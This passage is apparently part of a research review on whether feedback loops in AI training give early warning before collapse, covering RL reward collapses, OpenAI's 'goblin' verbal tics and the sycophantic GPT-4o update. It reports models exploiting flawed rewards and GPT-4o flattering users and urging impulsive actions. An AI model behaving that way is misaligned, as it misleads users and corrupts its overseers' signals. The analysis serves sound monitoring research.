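Every run without control collapsed. The monitor prevented collapse, but so did every other way of reducing the synthetic share. Holding that share at a constant 27% gave a better final perplexity than the monitor, by a margin several times larger than the variation between runs. Shuffling the trust scores made no clear difference to the average result, although it made the outcome much less consistent. On this evidence, the benefit came from using less synthetic text, and there was no sign that the monitor reduced it at the right moments.

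Final entropy was also nearly the same in all four stable conditions, even though perplexity ranged from 10.9 to 13.7. Final entropy therefore distinguished collapsed models from stable ones but was of little use for comparing the quality of the stable models.

Zhang replies that the comparison is unfair to the monitor because the fixed 27% came from the monitor's own average, which a developer would not know in advance. Zhang adds that TinyStories is a persistently risky setting, where a cautious constant share works well, and expects an adaptive method to do better when the data's reliability changes or is unknown.

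The first part of the reply is somewhat convincing, since the monitor did find a workable share by itself. But a developer would not have needed the exact number, because a fixed 50% also prevented collapse in every run. A synthetic share of 27% also presumably means the other 73% was original stories, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the monitor works without continued access to real data. It is plausible that the monitor would do better than a fixed share under changing conditions, but this still needs a test. One option is to compare the two in a loop whose synthetic text suddenly gets worse halfway through, with the fixed share chosen beforehand from a separate trial run.

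## Do reinforcement learning runs show signs before they fail?

Some reinforcement learning runs show measurable changes before their performance collapses, but most of the usual metrics change in much the same way in successful runs. The best-documented warning rule combines three metrics and detected three similar collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance. Other runs showed no early warning, either because the reward did harm from the first step or because the signal changed only when accuracy did.

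### How the reward closes the loop

In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and the training algorithm uses the answers' scores to update the model before the next round. Each round is one training step, and a run has hundreds of steps, so it provides far more measurements than a retraining experiment with ten generations.

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that judges each answer against other answers to the same question. The *advantage* of an answer is

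(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In a group of four where one answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the advantages are 1.5 and −0.5. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

### When agreement is the reward

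The reward often comes from outside the loop, for example from a list of correct answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without such a list. The model wrote 32 solutions to each maths problem, and every solution that ended in the most common answer earned a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.375 if 12 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 are scattered across many answers, but it is 1 if all 32 reach the same wrong answer.

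Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already gives most often. If the model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer wins a vote among 31 samples about 87% of the time, and training then makes it even more common. If the percentages are reversed, the right answer wins about 87% of the time and training reinforces it instead.

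On each of three training sets, accuracy on separate competition problems roughly doubled at its peak, and on two of them the method matched training with the correct answers. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while a run trained with the correct answers kept improving. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the other sets when training continued past two passes through the data.

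The two signals that Shafayat and colleagues plotted, the self-made reward and the model's divergence from its starting state, gave no advance warning. Both jumped as accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Such text has high entropy, so an alarm for falling entropy would have missed this failure. Comparing final answers across unrelated problems would reveal it, but the reward is based only on comparing answers to the same problem. The researchers' remedy is to stop training when accuracy drops on a small set of problems with known answers, which measures the failure directly.

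*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the early gains depend on the model. Majority voting improved only a model with extra mathematical pretraining. Another model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged towards a single output. Rewarding a model for its own certainty led to collapse in every setting tested.

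Researchers recommend watching for a training reward that levels off while test scores stay flat. In runs with eight training problems and correct answers, the reward levelled off after 55 steps for Llama-3.2-3B and after 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. By then, Llama had gained 10.8 points on a standard maths test and Qwen 29.7. But they date the levelling-off from the first step that reaches 99% of the run's highest reward, which is known only after the run ends, so monitoring a run in progress would require a different definition.

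Training reward can also rise normally when a model is being trained on wrong answers. In another experiment, the team replaced the correct answers to up to 90% of the training problems with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Llama's training reward on maths rose almost identically however many answers were replaced, but its test results got worse once half of the answers were wrong.

### When the model writes its own marking scheme

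Many tasks have no single correct answer, so developers sometimes score a model's answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a second model checks one by one. The reward is the share of criteria met. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained did the research for the rubrics and wrote them itself. After each round, the improved model wrote the rubrics for the next.

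Their warning signal is *polarisation*, the share of answers that score exactly 0 or at least 0.99. They recommend stopping training when it exceeds 0.15 or twice its previous value, whichever is higher. In a 30-billion-parameter model, polarisation was 0.096 after the first round, 0.054 after the second and 0.195 after the third, which exceeded the threshold. The team deliberately continued training, and the average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round. Training broke down completely in the fifth. They report the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model.

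The alarm therefore came one round early, but polarisation can also rise because the model is getting better. The self-made rubrics that Mei and colleagues analysed had about ten criteria each. If the model meets each criterion independently and its success rate on each rises from 75% to 85%, the share of perfect scores rises from 6% to 20%, and the alarm goes off. Both stress tests ended in failure, so they can't show how often this happens in a healthy loop. Only running a healthy loop for five rounds could show that.

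### Entropy and the spread of rewards

Entropy and the spread of rewards within a group are closely related. A model with low entropy writes nearly the same answer every time, so the whole group tends to succeed or fail together. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* and each group has *g* answers, the expected variance of the rewards within a group is

*p*(1 − *p*)(*g* − 1)/*g*.

The first part is the variance of a single success-or-failure reward. The factor (*g* − 1)/*g* comes from measuring the spread around the group's own average. At success rate *p*, the chance that all rewards in a group are equal is *p*^*g* + (1 − *p*)^*g*. With groups of eight, that chance passes one half when the success rate drops below 8.3%, and most groups then provide no learning signal.

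Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested whether these quantities predict a failed run. They trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on worked solutions for different lengths of time, then gave each version 400 steps of reinforcement learning. The entropy figures below come from one seed and the success rates are averages over three:

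| Passes through the worked solutions | Entropy before reinforcement learning (nats) | Fall in entropy, steps 10 to 150 | Success in one attempt before reinforcement learning | Best success in ten attempts during it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | 18.7% | 48.1% |

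The version with the most preparation did worst afterwards, although it had looked best beforehand. In one run, its success rate per attempt fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2% at step 200. By the formula above, the share of groups from which it learned nothing rose from about half to 85%.

Aphale and Liu propose checking entropy before training starts and again during its early steps. Both checks miss a case in their own table, the version with 3.8 passes, which looked second healthiest on each check but finished second worst. Across all runs, the correlation with the final outcome was 0.69 for entropy and −0.75 for the initial success rate, so a high initial success rate predicted failure at least as well as low entropy did. The failure also looks milder with 128 attempts per problem instead of 20. In that larger test, the trained versions at the two ends of the table scored 59.7% and 55.3%.

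Entropy levels aren't comparable between models either. The cutoff for Qwen was 0.18 nats. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B averaged 0.185 nats after the same 5.8 passes and did not collapse, probably because it solved about 40% of problems per attempt, which kept it far above the 8.3% threshold. Aphale and Liu claim only that lower entropy means higher risk within one series of models.

A small spread of rewards has a different ambiguity, since it can mean either that a model has mastered its problems or that it can't solve them. Just as many groups have uniform rewards at a success rate of 98% as at 2%. The average reward normally distinguishes these cases, but not under majority voting, where a model that always repeats one wrong answer also gets a perfect reward.

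Varied answers don't guarantee that a run is healthy. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's solutions to maths problems were more varied than Qwen's, although Llama generalised worse. Much of the variety came from reasoning that didn't support the final answer. When a judge model counted only solutions whose reasoning did support it, Llama's were no longer more varied.

### Divergence, gradients and mismatched software

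*Divergence from the starting model* measures how far training has shifted the model's probabilities. It detects sudden change, as in the majority-voting collapse, but it also increases when a model is learning something useful. Some developers add a penalty to keep the divergence small. Aphale and Liu tried one on their most heavily prepared model and it didn't help, presumably because the problem was already in the starting model.

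The *gradient norm* measures the size of the change to the model computed from a batch of answers. Abnormal values often accompany instability, and a value near zero means that the model is no longer getting a usable signal. The drop to near zero can come after performance has collapsed. In the rubric experiment, task scores had already collapsed by the fourth round, when the model could still learn, and the gradient vanished only in the fifth.

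A less obvious signal is disagreement between the program that samples answers and the one that trains the model. Developers usually use separate programs for the two jobs. Both use the same weights, but small numerical differences give slightly different probabilities. For each token, let *ρ* be the training program's probability divided by the sampling program's, so *ρ* is always 1 if the two agree. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures the disagreement as the standard deviation of *ρ* over all tokens in a step.

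One might expect this gap to remain at a constant low level, since the two programs synchronise their weights at every step. In a mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks), the gap grew as training went on. Dong and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let *X* be a token's contribution to the training objective. The tokens come from the sampling program, so the average that training actually maximises is the average of *X*/*ρ* under the training program's probabilities. Because 1/*ρ* averages to 1,

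average of *X*/*ρ* = average of *X* + covariance of *X* and 1/*ρ*.

The last term accidentally rewards disagreement between the programs. Training can increase this term by making the programs differ most where disagreement raises the objective, which creates a separate feedback loop.

Their experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model fit this account. A correction that reweights the tokens slowed both the growth of the gap and the fall in entropy, and it improved test scores. Developers limit how far a step may change individual tokens to stabilise training, but stricter limits made the gap grow faster. Limits on whole answers didn't produce the same growth.

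The gap is a promising signal for such models because it measures part of the cause of failure. Dong and colleagues compared how fast it grows under different set-ups, but they did not test it as an alarm. Its normal size also depends on the hardware, the numerical precision and the algorithm, so a threshold from one system may be wrong for another. And a model can learn to exploit a bad reward even when the gap is zero.

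### A tiny reward that takes over

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a warning sign in reinforcement learning. Some theories hold that living things try to minimise surprise, and the title refers to an old puzzle about why, in that case, they don't just sit in a dark room where nothing unexpected happens. Wang, an independent researcher, trained AI agents that did something similar to sitting in the dark room.

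The agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game, with at most 50 actions per attempt. Success earned 10 points and failure earned 0. Success was rare at first, so Wang added a small bonus for predicting what the agent would see next. At each step, the bonus was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. When the bonuses are added up over an attempt, the intermediate accuracies cancel, leaving 0.1 times the difference between the last accuracy and the first. The total therefore can't exceed 0.1 points, or 1% of the reward for success.

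This bonus made the agents collapse at all three model sizes (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). In the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate peaked at 34% at step 25, began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85, while the model's predictions became perfectly accurate. Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent and found that it visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and almost always repeated its previous action. It also made far fewer invalid moves (0.5% against 17.3%), so someone who checked only for errors would have judged it the better agent.

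The cause is the division by the group's standard deviation. Take a group in which every attempt fails. Attempt *i* then earns only λ*s*ᵢ, where λ is the size of the bonus and *s*ᵢ the change in prediction accuracy. The group's average is λ*s̄* and its standard deviation is λσ, where *s̄* and σ are the average and standard deviation of *s*. The advantage is

(λ*s*ᵢ − λ*s̄*) / λσ = (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / σ,

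and λ has disappeared. For example, four failed attempts with bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 have advantages of −0.93, −0.46, 0 and 1.39. The most predictable failure gets nearly as strong a push as a lone success in a group of four, which has an advantage of 1.5. Bonuses a tenth as large would give exactly the same advantages.

Wang's software calculated the average and standard deviation over individual steps, up to 200 per group, which allows even larger advantages. The measured advantages reached about 7.2, 9.1 and 7.3 for λ = 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and all three runs collapsed. λ cancels out as long as the bonus supplies most of the variation within the group. A penalty of 0.1 for invalid moves also contributed to that variation, and if it had dominated, λ would have had no influence either. Wang therefore identifies the bonus as the cause by comparing these runs with others that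 had the same penalty but no bonus, which never collapsed.

As the agent succeeds less often, more groups consist entirely of failures, so the bonus controls more of the training and success falls further. In one run, the share of all-failure groups climbed from 50–60% to 100% and stayed there, while in healthy runs it fell to about 25%. This share would be a natural warning signal for this kind of collapse because it rose before success reached zero and directly measures the mechanism.

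To confirm the mechanism, Wang removed one ingredient at a time. These are the success rates of the 4-billion-parameter agents in a final test of 140 games:

| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 42.9% |
| Bonus | 0.7% |
| Bonus, without division by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No bonus, without division by the standard deviation | 57.9% |
| Bonus, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 40.7% |

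The agent collapsed only when the bonus, the division and the all-failure groups were all present and the agent could influence the bonus. When the bonus was random but equally variable, success in training dropped to 23.4% but never to zero.

The study includes 74 training runs, three of them unfinished when Wang compiled the results. Before the runs ended, Wang recorded predictions in a public file. Some were wrong, including the predictions that collapse would come later in larger models and in runs with larger groups. Success fell to zero at steps 85, 135 and 80 with groups of 4, 8 and 16 respectively, so even closely related runs were not a reliable guide to when collapse would come.

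### The three-part alarm

Wang's warning rule requires that entropy has fallen, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and the average attempt has lasted at least 95% of the maximum length. The conditions tend to be met one after another, so the rule checks the run's whole history. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, then applied the rule once to 14 other runs with those thresholds unchanged.

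Three of those 14 runs collapsed, and in all three the alarm came before the collapse. The lead times were 73 steps with groups of 8, 53 steps with λ = 0.01 and 13 steps with groups of 16. The alarm also went off in one of the 11 healthy runs, for an agent whose bonus depended on its own stated confidence. That agent did as well as the baseline during training but scored only 38.6% in the final test, so the alarm may have detected a real weakness. Wang counts it as at most one false alarm, a rate of 9%.

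The 11 controls are a weaker test than they appear. Two of them had given Wang the idea of combining the signals. Another three had no prediction bonus and apparently made no predictions, in which case they could not have met the second condition. Of the remaining six, one triggered an alarm. The three detected collapses were also in runs similar to those used for calibration, with the same game and the same bonus. Five later collapses, including two in an online shopping simulation, would have been a more varied test, but Wang never scored them. One of the shopping agents never rose above 9.4% success, so it had hardly any healthy phase during which a warning could have been given.

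The length condition is also close to a measure of failure. Successful attempts end early, so few attempts can have succeeded if the average is 47.5 actions out of a possible 50. If a success takes 25 actions, at most 10% of attempts can have succeeded. Wang dates collapse from the start of a lasting period with a success rate of 6.5% or less. A fair comparison would be with a simple alarm on the success rate during training.

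It is also unclear how much time the alarm leaves for repair. Removing the division by the standard deviation prevents collapse when done from the start, but when Wang resumed a collapsed run with this change, 70 steps after its success rate first reached zero, the next 11 evaluations were all zero. Slowly shrinking the bonus over the whole run also failed, but removing it before the downturn saved the agent, which ended with a success rate of 40.1%. Intervention therefore probably has to come before the downturn, which began about 40 steps before success reached zero in the standard 4-billion-parameter run. If the run with the 13-step warning followed a similar course, its alarm came too late. Wang did not test an intervention triggered by the alarm.

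Some runs collapse without meeting the rule's length condition. Wang also tried using the correct predictions as ordinary training examples instead of rewarding them. This did no harm in ALFWorld at 4 billion parameters, but two of three runs at 8 billion ended with no successes. One of these had been ahead of every other run of its size, at 71.9%, before it fell to zero around step 85. Wang considers these collapses a different type of failure, not misses by the alarm, but a developer who relied on it would have lost both runs without warning.

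### Why falling entropy was not enough

Wang combined three conditions because entropy alone raised false alarms in three situations:

- An agent without the division by the standard deviation dropped to an entropy of 0.095 while it was succeeding. It had become more certain because it had found actions that worked.
- An agent whose prediction bonus had a separate cap dropped to 0.094 early in training, although its predictions were getting less accurate. It later underperformed but didn't collapse.
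- An agent that learned the predictions as training examples dropped to 0.04 just before a breakthrough, in which its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

The last case is especially hard to handle with any fixed threshold, because entropy dropped to almost the same value, 0.03, in one of the 8-billion-parameter agents that failed on the same kind of training. Entropy also recovered after the collapses caused by the bonus, to between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on model size. A developer who looked only at the current value could mistake a collapsed agent for a healthy one, and a successful agent for one about to fail.

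Practitioners describe similar patterns, but their accounts don't provide false-alarm rates. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30, and a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma advises checking it together with the spread of rewards and the length of the output, a combination similar to Wang's. All the runs used one or a few graphics processors. Verma organised the book around runs that failed, so he doesn't count the healthy runs that had the same readings.

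Verma also describes a ranking that changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 with 500. A measured drop of ten points between two 36-sample tests could therefore be chance. A warning's lead time is equally uncertain if it depends on when performance began to fall.

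## Has self-reinforcing amplification appeared in deployed models, and was it measurable early?

Amplification through a training loop probably occurred in at least one series of deployed models. OpenAI's models used the word "goblin" increasingly often over several releases, and the company measured the increase roughly four months before it found the cause. The evidence points to a badly weighted reward as the cause of the better-known case, the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, and a loop isn't needed to explain it.

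### The creature words

From GPT-5.1 onwards, ChatGPT's answers contained a growing number of metaphors about goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Users complain that GPT-5.1 is overfamiliar, and OpenAI checks its verbal tics. Since the launch, use of "goblin" has risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. |
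| No date given | Training of GPT-5.5 begins. Nobody has found the cause yet. |
| By mid-March 2026 | The words become more common still with GPT-5.4. A second analysis links them to the "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI then retires. |
| By late April 2026 | Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, notice the creatures at once. OpenAI adds an instruction to suppress them. |
| 29 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes its explanation. |

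ChatGPT users could choose a style called Nerdy, with instructions for the model to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy setting as without it.

OpenAI next compared answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that had none. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by the words would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, and an unaffected reward would score those answers higher in at least 16 of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time. The 1.3% figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because OpenAI picked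 this reward out of several for its unusual results. But the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses also suggests that the reward favoured creature words.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Even so, mentions without those instructions rose during training by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from one setting to the rest of the model's behaviour, and describes a loop with five steps:

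1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The model produces more answers with such words during reinforcement learning.
4. Some of the model's answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given.
5. After that training, the model uses the words even more readily.

The first three steps are ordinary learning from a reward. The fourth creates a feedback loop, because the model's own answers become training data. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

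### How much of the growth came from the loop?

OpenAI has documented every part of the loop, but it has not measured how much the loop contributed. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality, which suggests that something carried over. But its training began before anyone had identified the faulty reward, so the reward may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly.

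A simple equation separates the two influences. Let *x* be the excess use of a word over its normal rate. Each generation inherits *a* times the previous model's excess through reused answers, and the reward adds a fixed amount *b*:

*x*(next) = *a* · *x* + *b*.

Suppose *b* is 1 and the excess starts at 0. Without any reuse (*a* = 0), the excess is 1 in every generation. With a gain of 0.8, it reaches 1, 1.8 and 2.4 in the first three generations and levels off at 5. With a gain of 1.2, it reaches 1, 2.2 and 3.6 and keeps growing. Repeated increases are therefore evidence of carry-over, unless the reward's influence grew from one model to the next. But they can't show whether the excess would have leveled off or kept growing, because it rises for several generations in both cases.

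Removing only the reward would have shown whether the loop was self-reinforcing, because any further growth would have had to come from the loop. OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data. Doing both was a sensible repair, but even if the next model doesn't mention goblins, nobody will know which measure was necessary.

### Measured in November, explained in March

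The November count happened partly by luck. OpenAI was investigating complaints about tone, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI says their prevalence "did not look especially alarming" at the time.

This was a reasonable judgement about harm. A 175% rise multiplies a word's frequency by 2.75, so a very rare word stays rare. Suppose "goblin" had appeared in one of every 10,000 responses. In a million responses, the number containing the word would have risen from about 100 to 275, far more than chance would explain. But in a pre-release test with 1,000 prompts, the expected number would have risen from 0.1 to 0.275, so the test would most likely have found none in either model. A company with ChatGPT's traffic can easily measure such a change, but usually only after release.

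OpenAI couldn't tell from the count whether the habit would keep growing. To predict that, it needed to know where the word came from, and it eventually found out through a comparison that required only training answers and their rewards. If those records existed in November, the company could probably have found the cause before GPT-5.4.

By then, the available repairs differed considerably in speed and reach. Retiring the Nerdy personality took effect immediately and could have removed up to two thirds of all goblin mentions, if the users who had chosen it switched to another style. But that drop would have come from a change of settings, not a change in what the model had learned. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI had to rely on an instruction. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the text that Codex gives the model and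 became public a few days before the explanation did.

Nobody had set a threshold for overt failure in advance, so lead time in the strict sense can't be calculated. But about four months passed between the first measurement and the first repair, and during that time the company released one more model with the problem and started training another.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This tendency to please at the expense of honesty is called sycophancy.

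OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published three days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

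A made-up example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.76 to 0.66. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.75 to 0.70, and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards it. The flattering answer has the higher total whenever user ratings count for more than 40%.

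Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first time the company had added such a reward, and he considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. However, the shorter account describes user ratings as a regular part of OpenAI's training, so the new part may have been how directly the ratings entered the reward.

### What the tests and the testers found

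The update passed the quantitative checks. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose this version from a handful of candidates. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

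OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, although some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off and others worried about its tone and style. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said this team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. If the employees are right, some people at the company had identified the problem by name before the launch.

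OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its deployment process, so it had to weigh favorable metrics against a subjective impression. It relied on the metrics, and later called this the wrong decision. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured user approval, and the company wanted to know whether user approval had become a misleading guide to quality. Flattery improved both the reward and the test result, so a bigger sample would only have made the misleading result more precise. This is the same mistake as defining collapse by the signal that is supposed to predict it.

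Signs had also appeared before the update. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's strategy chief told the Times that these emails had alerted it to the new behaviour. At the time, OpenAI was monitoring conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

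OpenAI responded quickly once users complained in public. By Sunday 27 April, it had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company could move this quickly because it still had the previous version, whereas GPT-5.5 had no finished replacement when employees noticed goblins in its output.

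But the previous version, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. If the A/B test compared the new version with the March one, which would be normal practice, it measured only the effect of the latest change to a model that was already sycophantic.

*A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) distinguishes *local drift*, measured from the previous generation, from *cumulative drift*, measured from the starting point. If five updates each shift a model's tone by one unit in the same direction, local drift is 1 at each update, and cumulative drift reaches 5. A developer who tests each update only against its predecessor would see five small changes but would not measure the cumulative drift.

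### A feedback loop or a badly chosen reward?

Training on user ratings made ChatGPT a recursive system, but that does not by itself show self-reinforcing amplification. For amplification, users' ratings of a more flattering model would have to make its successor more flattering still, and neither OpenAI nor the Times documents such a second round. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A single round of training on a badly weighted reward is enough to explain what happened.

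A loop could plausibly have developed if the update had stayed in place, though this is conjecture. People who enjoy flattery would have had more reason to stay and rate responses, and people who dislike it more reason to leave, so the next round of ratings could have been more biased than the first.

In the creature-word case, a bad reward started the growth and reused answers probably sustained it. A developer can test a reward before training by writing pairs of answers that differ only in flattery or in a creature word and checking which scores higher. To monitor a loop, the developer has to measure the same quantity over several generations, because the loop's gain depends on how many of the model's answers return to its training data and how strongly the next model imitates them.

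### Loops that run without training

A deployed model can also process its own output repeatedly while its weights stay fixed. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) linked an image generator to a model that describes images, and used each description as the prompt for the next image. They ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 varied prompts at seven temperatures, 700 runs in total.

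They measured change as the cosine distance between numerical representations of the prompts, which is 0 for texts with the same meaning and around 1 for unrelated ones. The distance from the original prompt rose quickly and settled at 0.85 to 0.87, so little of the starting content was left. The distance between successive prompts stabilized after about 20 rounds, at 0.13 for the lowest temperatures and 0.22 for the highest. Many runs ended in stock scenes such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and grand interiors.

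Hintze and colleagues count 12 such motifs. That number is uncertain, because their grouping method divides any set of texts into clusters, and it found more clusters at each single temperature (14 to 20) than in all the runs together. The convergence itself looks more robust, since it also appeared with 16 combinations of four image generators and four describing models. The describing model affected the size of the steps far more than the generator did.

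How fast such a loop appears to settle depends on the measure. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that the similarity between successive images in a similar loop was generally above 0.75 from the second round, and described this as rapid convergence. But in the experiment by Hintze's team, successive prompts were about that similar on average, and the runs still ended far from where they started. Similarity between successive outputs is therefore a poor measure of how far a loop has drifted or whether it has stopped changing.

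In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. The paraphrases tended to alternate between two forms, so each one resembled the version two steps earlier more than the one just before it. To measure this, the team took the average edit distance between texts two steps apart, scaled from 0 to 1, and subtracted it from 1. Llama3-70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. A perfect two-step cycle would score 1, but so would a text that had stopped changing, so the evidence for a cycle comes from comparing these distances with those between neighbouring versions. Switching between models or prompts at random didn't break the pattern. However, the procedure encouraged convergence because the team always passed on the most probable of ten candidate paraphrases.

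### When two copies of a model talk to each other

Anthropic has measured a similar effect in its own products. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of the conversations drifted from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with almost no words. This end state became known as the "spiritual bliss attractor". It was less common when the models had a task. In tests where they played assigned roles, they reached it within 50 turns about 13% of the time, according to IFLScience's *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor*.

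Conversations with later models ended differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The bliss state appeared in 32% of conversations with Opus 4.1 and was absent from the 4.5 generation onwards. But 66% of conversations with Sonnet 4.6 and 57% with Opus 4.6 dwindled to single emojis, and 55% of those with Mythos Preview kept returning to being unable to end. A developer who counted only bliss would have missed these endings and concluded that the problem was solved.

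The choice of categories can reverse the finding. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models from other developers reach the bliss state in the first half of a dialogue and stay there. Anthropic's comparison did not include Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's definition of that state also includes "symbolic compression", which might cover some of the exchanges Anthropic counts as emoji collapse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also assigned the categories, so human ratings of a sample would make the result more convincing.

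In their own experiment, Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They found that a model debating a copy of itself ends in its own region, whatever the topic. As evidence, they divide the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own messages. The ratio exceeds 1 for every model, ranging from 1.50 to 4.08. But the squared distance includes that spread, so the ratio can never fall below 1, and two identical clusters would score 2. Repeated runs with new random seeds are better evidence, because they returned to similar regions.

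None of these loops changes the model, so each new conversation starts afresh. A developer can also study hundreds of complete runs in a short time. This makes the loops convenient for testing warning signals, but developers would still need to check that a signal that works there also works in training.

### Someone has to know what to count

The creature words and the flattery both appeared without a collapse of general ability. OpenAI says the creature words, unlike ordinary faults, didn't show up as a falling test score or a jump in a training metric. It had chosen the candidates for the GPT-4o update for their high scores on intelligence and safety tests. The two cases show that an unwanted habit can reach hundreds of millions of users while the standard measures look fine, but not whether any signal can predict a loss of accuracy or diversity.

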